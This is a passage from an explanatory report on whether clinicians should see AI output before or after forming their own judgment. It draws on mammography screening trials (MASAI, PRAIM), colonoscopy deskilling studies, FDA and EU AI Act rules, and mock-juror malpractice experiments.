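The AI alone scored 0.865. It raised the radiologists' average score by 0.033 in sequential reading, when they had just rated the lesion themselves, and by 0.067 in concurrent reading, when they had not. All three concurrent gains were statistically significant, but none of the three sequential gains was. A manufacturer that planned to sell the system for concurrent use but tested it sequentially would have measured about half the benefit and might have concluded that the system didn't help.

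Barinov and colleagues blame confirmation bias, but the size of the effect is uncertain. All three radiologists did the sequential readings first, so by the concurrent session they had practised with the system on the same 500 lesions. In the later session they also rated 50 lesions without AI. The accuracy of those ratings could have shown whether the radiologists had simply improved, but Barinov and colleagues used the ratings to measure consistency and did not report their accuracy. The lead author was affiliated with Koios Medical, which makes the system.

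A single-sitting study can also overstate the software's benefit if people hurry through the unaided reading, as the kidney specialists who used GPT-5 may have done. Reluctance to revise a first reading has the opposite effect, so the overall error depends on which tendency is stronger. If a hospital intends to use the software sequentially, its clinicians will also be reluctant to revise, so it is right for the study to include that effect.

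The ultrasound experiment also measured how similarly the radiologists ranked the lesions, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation between pairs of radiologists rose from 0.42–0.55 when they worked alone to 0.56–0.66 in sequential reading and 0.62–0.75 in concurrent reading. In concurrent reading, where they all saw the AI's assessment first, the radiologists agreed with one another more than each agreed with their own unaided ratings from a month before (0.53–0.60). Although consistency is usually desirable, a second reader is less useful for catching the first reader's mistakes if the same AI has influenced both.

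Barinov and colleagues suggest that concurrent reading did clearly better here, while sequential reading was slightly ahead for nodules and polyps, because the task was diagnosis rather than detection. In detection, a radiologist can combine two lists of suspicious places in either order, and adding a nodule marked by the software doesn't contradict anything already on the list. In diagnosis, each lesion has only one answer, so a radiologist who accepts a different answer from the AI has to give up their own. Consistent with this, the veterinary radiologists added findings more readily than they withdrew them.

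The distinction also matters for lung software, because some systems both mark nodules and estimate whether they are malignant. Of the four studies of malignancy estimates in Ewals and colleagues' review, three showed doctors the AI's estimate only after they had rated the nodule themselves. The doctors' AUC still rose by 0.03 to 0.07, so they did use the advice. If the ultrasound result holds for lung nodules, the same doctors would have gained more from seeing the estimate at the start.

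## Evidence from screening programmes and clinics

In most of the experiments described so far, clinicians read stored cases, and their answers did not affect patients' care. The largest studies of AI in real use come from breast screening. Radiologists in Sweden and Germany used AI while deciding which of about 300,000 women needed further tests. In both countries, they saw part of the AI's output before reading the mammograms and part of it afterwards.

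### The score first, the marks second

Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Kristina Lång's group at Lund University assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. The trial's public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), states that readers received risk scores and marks from the AI, but not when. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues give the order in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, their report on the first 80,033 women.

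The software, Transpara, rated each mammogram's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. Radiologists saw this score in their worklist and on the image monitor, so they knew it before they started reading and used it concurrently. For scores of 8 or higher, the software could also mark suspicious places. Radiologists used these marks sequentially, reading the mammogram first without them and then with them.

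The score also determined whether one radiologist read the mammogram (scores 1 to 9) or two did (score 10). The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region. The software flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the flag was an obvious false positive.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed the score early "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected low scores to prevent false alarms and high scores to prevent missed cancers. A perfect reasoner would also use the score this way, because the same faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in a woman with a high score. Radiologists found cancer in 72 of every 1,000 women with a score of 10 and in 0.2 of every 1,000 with a score of 7 or below.

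The radiologists often overrode the score. They recalled 189 of the 490 women with the special flag, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. They decided against recalling the other 301, about six in ten of those flagged, even though recall was supposed to be the default.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in the full trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and AI reduced the number of readings by 44.2%. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group, and the two groups had almost the same number of false positives (617 and 614).

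The 44.2% reduction is in the number of readings, not the time spent reading. It comes from having one radiologist instead of two read about nine in ten mammograms, and it doesn't account for any extra time radiologists spend looking at a mammogram again with the AI's marks.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of ruling out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20% with AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

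These rates imply that radiologists in the AI group found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Among the first 80,033 women, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue.

Lång and colleagues argue that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate stayed the same. But a radiologist who relaxes after seeing a low score will miss cancers rather than produce false positives. Single reading also tends to reduce false positives, which could have hidden an increase caused by the AI. Interval cancers are better evidence, because many cancers missed at low scores would later be diagnosed as interval cancers.

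### A warning after the radiologist has answered "normal"

In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists received a warning only if they had called a highly suspicious mammogram normal. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, compared 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software with 201,079 for whom neither did. The authors came from the University of Lübeck, several screening centres and Vara, which makes the software.

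The warning is called the *safety net*. Radiologists first read the mammogram without it. If they call the mammogram normal but the AI rates it as highly suspicious, the software shows an alert and the suspicious area, and they must decide whether to keep or change their answer. If they called the mammogram suspicious, no alert appears.

| Stage | Women in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Screened | 260,739 |
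| AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist answered "normal" and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Diagnosed with breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the safety net's alerts, whereas the veterinary radiologists rarely changed an answer when the AI disagreed. The design of the safety net probably explains much of the difference. Alerts were rare, they showed the radiologist where to look, and the developers had tuned the model to avoid false alarms. Changing an answer also did not commit the radiologist to recalling the woman, because a suspicious reading leads to a meeting of at least three radiologists, who make that decision together.

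Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be an overestimate, because the other radiologist might have called some of the same mammograms suspicious. The safety net helped detect up to 12% of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and learning how many of those women had cancer will take two to three years of follow-up.

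The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net mammograms and 30 seconds for those for which the AI gave no output. Because the AI rated only 1.5% of mammograms highly suspicious, the extra time averages about one second per mammogram. Sequential reading added far more time in the lung nodule experiments, where radiologists reviewed the marks on every scan.

Part of PRAIM was concurrent, though. The software also tagged 59% of the AI group's mammograms as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in the worklist before reading. Safety-net cases lacked the tag, which was a weak hint that something might be wrong, so radiologists' first answers in those cases were not fully independent of the AI.

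The tags may have made some radiologists less careful. Among mammograms that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 women in the comparison group, or 0.13 and 0.23 per 1,000. But they recalled slightly more of these women in the AI group (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't suggest that they read the mammograms less carefully. The cancer counts are also small, and the groups were not randomised. Even if the tags caused the whole difference, they led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the safety net probably helped them find.

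### Why the screening results do not settle the order

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| AI output shown before reading | Risk score | "Normal" tag |
| AI output shown after a first reading | Marks, for scores of 8 to 10 | Safety-net alert |
| How women entered the AI group | At random | By the radiologist's choice of software |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7, after adjustment |
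| Women recalled, with and without AI | 2.2% and 2.0% (first 80,033 women) | 3.7% and 3.8%, after adjustment |

Both studies compared AI with no AI, and neither compared sequential with concurrent review. MASAI also changed the number of radiologists who read each mammogram. To measure the effect of order, the trial would have needed a third group with the same AI scores and number of readers as the AI group, in which radiologists saw the AI's marks from the start.

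Another problem with PRAIM is that radiologists chose when to use the AI software. Some used it for mammograms tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked a useful zoom function. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. Adjusting for this behaviour more than doubled the difference, making the detection rate 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

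Comparing MASAI's gain with PRAIM's would not help either, because the programmes used different software and screened different age groups, and the German radiologists recalled almost twice as many women. The two radiologists also read independently in Germany, whereas in Sweden the second saw the first one's assessment.

Screening programmes can also hide the AI's output from radiologists while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD study, the AI worked as an independent third reader and radiologists could not see its results. A mammogram above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting even if no radiologist had selected it. Eisemann and colleagues report that in the same study, the AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. Where the rules on double reading allow it,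 this arrangement prevents anchoring on the AI during the first reading without requiring anyone to read the same mammogram twice.

### Unaided skill after routine AI use

The order of reading might also affect how well doctors work without AI. Sequential readers practise unaided on every case, which concurrent readers may rarely do. Colonoscopy offers a test of this effect in concurrent users, because the software marks possible polyps on the live video while the doctor examines the bowel.

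Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used the AI. The study covered 19 doctors with an average of 28 years' experience. In the three months before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI.

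A drop of six percentage points is large, but the AI may not have caused it. The study was observational, and the patients seen before and after the AI was introduced differed. More of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But other differences may have lowered it, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, and these are the adenomas that matter most for preventing cancer.

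In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas with or without AI. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might instead have changed their habits. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less when the software was on, a habit that could persist when it is off.

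A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
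|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval includes a drop of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have masked a loss.

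Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing of the measurements explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the Polish drop could be a temporary effect of switching between working with and without AI. A temporary drop would still matter to a hospital where the software sometimes fails or is available in only some rooms.

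Neither study included doctors who searched the bowel before seeing the AI's marks, so these results don't show that sequential reading protects skills. It is still reasonable to expect regular unaided practice to protect them.

### Novices who trained with AI

Doctors still learning to diagnose have less skill to lose and may learn from the AI. He, Li and colleagues tested this in two experiments in which medical novices diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans (*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, 2025).

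In the first experiment, novices had AI during their training, during the practice cases that followed, during both, or not at all. The table shows their accuracy on the practice cases.

| | No AI in practice | AI in practice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in training | 68% | 75% |
| AI in training | 71% | 81% |

Even when they practised without AI, novices who had trained with it were more accurate than novices who never had it. They raised fewer false alarms, but they also seemed to miss slightly more cancers.

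Training with AI also affected how novices used its advice. Those who had trained with AI went against its correct predictions 16% of the time, compared with 23% for those who first used it in practice. When the AI was wrong, the two groups went against it about equally often (65% and 67%). Training with AI therefore seems to have reduced underreliance without increasing overreliance, whereas changing the reading order has usually reduced one while increasing the other.

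The second experiment was a better test of learning during use. One group of novices had AI for the first 15 of 30 practice cases and worked alone on the last 15. On those last 15, they were ten percentage points more accurate than novices who had never had AI, and they missed fewer cancers. The online workers in Green and Chen's study also seemed to learn from an algorithm's estimates.

The breast ultrasound experiment suggested that AI can also make a second opinion less useful. He and colleagues simulated committees in which a third novice broke ties between two others. In both experiments, the committees without AI were about six percentage points less accurate than they would have been if the novices' errors had been unrelated. This shortfall was only three points for novices who had used AI in the first half of practice and were now working without it, but seven points for novices in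 the first experiment who had AI only in training. Whether AI makes colleagues' errors more alike may therefore depend on when they use it.

These experiments compared phases of learning, not the order of reading within a case. They were also short, and a novice who gains from 15 assisted cases could still lose skill over years of routine AI use. In colonoscopy, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who trained with AI, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

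### Why eye doctors worried about time

Even if deciding first protects accuracy or skill, clinicians have to be willing to do it. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, interviewed ophthalmologists and watched them work at and around Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, which has used AI since 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by high blood sugar. They then built a prototype with three steps to reduce anchoring and showed it to six ophthalmologists. The steps asked doctors to consider the case before seeing the AI's assessment, justify their decision, and consider the opposite conclusion.

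The ophthalmologists recognised the danger of anchoring, which was a particular concern because the AI looks only for diabetic retinopathy. An image without marks may still show glaucoma or a tumour, and a doctor who takes the lack of marks to mean a healthy eye could miss either.

They objected mainly to the time the steps would take. Denmark had 383 ophthalmologists for nearly 700,000 patients in 2018, or about 1,800 patients each. At the Aalborg hospital, diabetes patients wait for their results on the day of the screening, and the doctor must finish each case within an hour of receiving the images. Each case includes five photographs of each eye, a cross-sectional scan and the patient's medical record. Typing a justification for every healthy eye would add work to many cases where it could not change anything.

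The doctors disagreed about whether the steps would make them more accurate, and some thought their accuracy could not improve. Others expected the steps to help them stay focused through the day. They saw more value in the steps for complex cases, which suggests using them selectively, as with PRAIM's safety net. But these are opinions about a prototype, and Bach and colleagues did not measure accuracy or time. The first step may cause less delay than feared, since the veterinary radiologists took no longer when they answered first, although they barely used the AI.

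### Reports drafted before the radiologist reads

Some newer tools go beyond marks or scores and draft the radiology report before the radiologist opens the scan. A radiologist who starts from the draft is reading concurrently, but has more to accept or reject than a single mark. The draft indicates which findings are present, how important they are and, by omission, which parts of the image are normal. Leaving a sentence unchanged takes no effort, and the final report will not show whether the radiologist checked it.

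The experiments with missed cancers suggest that omissions are more dangerous than wrong statements. A radiologist can check a wrong statement against the image, but nothing in the draft prompts them to look for a finding it leaves out. Edit rates would not reveal this problem, because a radiologist may leave a draft unedited either because it is correct or because they missed the same finding.

A hospital could use the same software sequentially by hiding the draft until the radiologist has recorded the main findings, then showing only where the draft differs from them. This would save less time than starting from a finished text, but the radiologist could still use the draft for wording and routine measurements.

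## Legal requirements and malpractice liability

American and European rules on medical AI often require that a person make the final decision and be able to disagree with the software. They almost never require that person to judge the case before seeing the AI output, which is the only one of these three requirements that would force a clinician to read sequentially.

| Rule | Must a person decide? | Must they be able to disagree with the AI? | Must they judge the case before seeing the AI output? |
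|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance as a second reader | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the product's instructions |
| FDA clearance for concurrent use | Yes | Yes | No |
| US exemption for decision-support software | Yes | Yes, by reviewing the reasons | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not explicitly | Yes | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for decisions with serious effects, with exceptions | In effect | No |
| Independent double reading | Yes, two people | Yes | No, only before seeing the other reader's answer |

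### Second-reader and concurrent labels

To sell CAD software in the United States, a company usually has to show the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For software that marks certain images, including mammograms and chest X-rays, the company must also show that the product improves readers' performance when they follow the instructions. The order of reading is part of those instructions, so the company has to choose an order before testing.

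The FDA's guidance describes a different test for each reading order. For a second-reader product, radiologists read each case without the software's marks and then immediately with them, possibly in the same session. For a concurrent product, they read the cases without the marks in one session and with the marks available throughout in another. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions and asks companies that choose a different gap to justify it with data. The guidance is advisory, so companies may use another approach if it meets the legal requirements. The FDA still lists the 2022 version as final.

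Both tests compare reading with the software to reading without it, and neither compares sequential with concurrent reading. A second-reader label therefore means that the company tested the product sequentially and asked to sell it for that use, not that the FDA found sequential reading safer. Two companies with equally good software could get different labels because one wanted to promise shorter reading times.

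The choice of test can also affect how good a product looks. A sequential test can understate the benefit of concurrent use, as the breast ultrasound experiment suggested, but it also gives readers a second look at every case, which may help them even without the software. The FDA partly accounts for this by accepting double reading by two clinicians as a comparison for second-reader products. This comparison shows whether the software helps as much as a second clinician, but not how much the same reader would have gained by looking again.

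Clinicians must still search the full image when software is labeled for concurrent reading. In September 2023, the FDA cleared Overjet's PARL Assist, which marks dark areas around the roots of teeth on dental X-rays. The intended-use statement, reproduced in Innolitics' database of FDA clearances, describes it as "concurrent read" software and says it does not replace the dentist's complete review. A dentist may look at the marks immediately but is still supposed to examine the rest of the X-ray, and the software's output would not show whether the dentist had done so.

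A device's label restricts the company that sells it more than the clinicians who use it. US law generally lets doctors use a legally sold device in ways its label does not cover, so a radiologist who turns on a second-reader AI's marks at the start of a reading is not breaking the FDA's rules. Gleeson and colleagues use the term "off-label" for radiologists who check only what the AI has marked. A patient's lawyer could still ask why the radiologist did not follow the label's instructions.

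### The right to review the reasons

Some software that advises doctors doesn't need FDA clearance, because in 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria from the legal definition of a medical device. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one criterion excludes software that analyses medical images or signals. This rules out most of the products in the image-reading experiments, but software that works from written case histories may qualify.

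The fourth criterion sounds most like sequential reading. The software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the full wording.

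"Independently" here describes how the doctor checks the reasons, not when. Suppose a program suggests a blood clot in the lung and lists the symptoms, test results and guideline behind the suggestion. The program could meet the criterion even if the doctor sees all of this before forming an opinion, because the doctor can still review the basis. A program that names only the disease would probably fail, even if every doctor using it recorded a diagnosis first.

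The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a program does not become a medical device just because a doctor accepts its suggestion without reading the reasons. Reasons can also mislead, as citations seem to have done in one of the language-model experiments.

The FDA revised its interpretation of the criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January, according to a transcript of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the FDA will now consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it applies the fourth criterion. Of the changes, the attention to urgency bears most on clinicians' reliance, because a doctor treating a possible stroke may have a full list of reasons on the screen and no time to read it. Requiring a provisional diagnosis would leave the doctor even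 less time.

Software that fails a criterion is not illegal. It becomes a medical device, which the FDA can regulate like any other.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its text. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier believe it is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most diagnostic software. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, the company must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

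- understand what it can and cannot do
- remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

A radiologist who reads concurrently, with the AI's marks visible from the start, seems to meet all of these requirements if they know about automation bias and have a button to dismiss each mark.

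For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Even this rule does not require a judgment made without the AI, because the two people are checking an answer the system has already given.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a company could read the "remain aware" requirement in Article 14 as a duty merely to put a warning in the manual. They argue that this would be too weak, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. Their reading fits the evidence better, since researchers have had little success in reducing overreliance by training people about automation bias or prompting them to check.

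Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows sequential reading but does not require it. The company that makes the system can build oversight measures into it or identify measures for the hospital to carry out. Hiding the output until the radiologist has answered could be either kind. The measures must also be proportionate to the risk, so a company might hide the output only for the kinds of case in which its software often fails.

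Article 14 names only overreliance, which could lead companies to encourage the opposite error. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a company might comply by encouraging people to correct the system too much, for example by displaying doubts about its output. The people affected by the system would then be harmed when users rejected good advice. In the earlier accuracy model, the review order with less overreliance led to fewer correct diagnoses when the AI was good. Article 14's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, and these include the risk that a radiologist misses a cancer by dismissing a correct mark.

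The company that supplies the software has the duty to make people aware of automation bias, but the hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads and often has a say in when the output appears. A separate provision, Article 26, requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is plausible to read the two articles together, which would require hospitals to address the causes of automation bias that they control.

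One wrong diagnosis rarely proves automation bias, because the clinician might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine working conditions and records, including time stamps that suggest people weren't paying attention. Sequential reading would give those experts much better evidence, because stored provisional answers show how often radiologists abandoned correct judgments, at least in cases where a biopsy or later scan established the correct diagnosis.

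### When the AI Act applies to medical software

The high-risk rules do not apply to medical devices yet. They were due to cover them from August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date.

Software already on the market by then is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore keep using an older nodule detector that never had to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. This deadline may apply to software for some public hospitals, depending on whether they count as public authorities.

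Manufacturers got a delay, but the industry association MedTech Europe had wanted the AI requirements for medical technology to apply only through existing device law. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it complained that industrial AI had received an exemption and medical devices had not. In *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the law firm Taylor Wessing also concluded that devices were not exempt. However, the European Union gave the Commission power to limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already offers equivalent protection, so Article 14 could still add less for medical software.

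The Act has an exemption for some software that builds on completed human work, but it does not cover AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device. It covers only the uses listed in a different part of the Act, such as education and credit scoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system with one of these uses may avoid the high-risk category if it is intended to improve the result of "a previously completed human activity" and poses no significant risk of harm. A company therefore gains nothing under this provision by selling its mammography CAD as a second reader, even though a second reader fits that description quite well.

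Laux and Ruschemeier doubt the reasoning behind such exemptions. One exemption applies only if the AI does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review, and they ask how anyone would prove that it had not. The question is justified because some clinicians in the sequential experiments switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

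Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises with suitable safeguards. If a radiologist reads the scan and signs the report, the decision seems to fall outside Article 22, whether the review is sequential or concurrent.

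SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used when deciding on loans. It argued that it only did preparatory work and that the lender made the decision. IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* recounts that the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that SCHUFA itself was making automated decisions. The holding depended on how heavily the lender relied on the score, even though a person at the bank could formally have decided otherwise.

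The medical equivalent of the SCHUFA case, which was about credit, would be a clinic that recalls every woman whose AI score exceeds a threshold while a radiologist approves each recall without properly examining the images. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision could count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the company and the user had met the AI Act's oversight requirements. It is unclear how far the reasoning in SCHUFA extends to a doctor who has examined the images.

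If a radiologist's provisional judgments often differed from the AI's output and the radiologist often kept them, that would be clear evidence that the AI was not deciding alone. But a hospital could show the same thing with concurrent reading by counting how often radiologists overrode the software. Radiologists in the MASAI trial often did so.

### Two independent readers and one AI

In several countries, two radiologists read each screening mammogram as standard practice. Where the readings are independent, as in Germany, each radiologist must judge the mammogram without knowing the other's answer. This is the closest screening comes to requiring a provisional judgment, and it has a similar purpose, because a second opinion catches more mistakes if the first has not influenced it.

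However, each radiologist's reading is independent only of the other radiologist's. In Germany's PRAIM study, both could see the AI's "normal" tags before reading, so the same tag could lead both to make the same mistake even if they never spoke to each other.

A rule requiring two human readings would also limit how a programme could use AI. For example, it would rule out MASAI's single reading of most mammograms but allow PRAIM's arrangement. To preserve the purpose of double reading, a programme could hide the AI output from at least one of the two radiologists until they had recorded their reading. That would keep one reading independent of both the AI and the other radiologist, and only one radiologist would need to look at the image again.

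### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Courts can influence when clinicians see AI output, even if no statute mentions it. In a malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the profession's standard and that this caused harm. If jurors judge one type of review more harshly, hospitals and insurers have a reason to avoid it.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 (earlier preprint: *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*). They asked 282 adults to read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a possible stroke. The doctors wanted to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make a bleed much worse, so they ordered a CT scan to rule out bleeding in the brain. The AI correctly flagged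 the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage, and a lawsuit followed.

In a study reported in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), half of the participants read that a radiologist had interpreted a scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it without AI and then again with the result, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times. Participants had first learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances, and they then said whether this radiologist had met that duty.

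After the single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the two readings. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 11 to 33 points. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after the single reading, but the relative increase calculated from the counts is 41%.

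The same team had used the brain-bleed case in an earlier experiment with more than 1,300 participants, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. That experiment also included a case about a missed chest abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives the brain-bleed results, which the table combines with those from the later experiment.

| What participants read about the missed bleed | Experiment | Sided with the patient |
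|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 2025 | 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 2025 | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it misses things | 2025 | about 33% |
| The AI found it | 2025 | nearly 75% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist read once | 2026 | 75% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist read before and after | 2026 | 53% |

In both experiments, about three-quarters of participants blamed a radiologist who read once and rejected a correct AI flag. When the radiologist read the images both before and after seeing the AI output, that share fell to roughly what it was with no AI, but more than half of participants still sided with the patient.

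### Order, effort or both

The second radiologist got more sympathy, which is odd because they missed the bleed twice, the second time despite a warning. The researchers did not examine why jurors were more lenient. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see the single reading as passive deference to the AI. The first explanation is plausible, but the second can't be right in this case because the radiologist who read once had overruled the AI.

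A simpler explanation is that jurors were more lenient towards the sequential radiologist for making more effort. That radiologist looked at the scan twice and the other looked once, so the experiment varied the number of readings as well as their order. Separating the two effects would have required a third group of jurors, who read about a radiologist who looked twice with the AI's result visible both times. If they were just as lenient towards that radiologist, the provisional judgment would not explain the leniency, and a hospital could get the same legal protection by having radiologists check again whenever they disagreed with the AI, which would take far less time than reading every scan twice.

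Bernstein and colleagues also expect double reading to prevent anchoring and reduce automation bias, and so presumably to make radiologists more accurate, but to lengthen reading times. The direct comparisons of the two orders give only patchy support for the gain in accuracy. A hospital that adopts sequential reading might therefore lower its legal risk in each lawsuit without reducing the number of missed bleeds.

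### The price of disagreeing with the AI

Penalties for rejecting correct flags would push clinicians towards accepting all flags. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you", and that patients have unnecessary scans and worry as a result. This incentive is a reason for overreliance separate from anchoring, since a radiologist could be sure that a flag is false and still order another test.

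Concurrent reading probably makes the pressure worse if jurors behave as they did in the experiment. Sequential reading would relieve some of it, but unless someone checked the time stamps, it would protect a radiologist who clicked past the flag in two seconds as well as one who rejected it carefully. Even the veterinary radiologists who hardly used the AI output would have had a record of two readings.

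Jurors were also more lenient towards radiologists when told how often the AI was wrong. In the 2025 experiment, when the AI had missed the bleed too, telling participants what share of its negative results were wrong cut support for the patient from a half to a third. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants given error rates also judged radiologists less harshly for disagreeing with a correct AI. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn otherwise. That explains the cases of disagreement better than the cases where both missed the bleed. When both missed it, jurors may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see, since the AI seldom missed one.

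In MASAI, as many as 72% of the AI's special flags for the riskiest mammograms may have been false alarms. A juror who hears only that the AI "flagged the mammogram" might assume the flag was almost certainly correct. Radiologists can defend themselves by quoting the false alarm rate, whether they use sequential or concurrent review, and this adds no time to their working day.

Jurors may also judge doctors who follow AI advice less harshly than doctors fear. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a physician who accepted or rejected AI advice to give standard or unusual treatment. The researchers concluded that following AI advice to give unusual treatment carries less legal risk than many people think. The experiment concerned treatment and did not vary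 the timing of the advice.

### How far mock jurors predict real cases

These experiments measure how lay people answer one question about the duty of care after reading a short description. Real jurors hear expert witnesses argue about whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, and they may see the scan. They also have to decide whether the mistake caused the harm and how much money to award.

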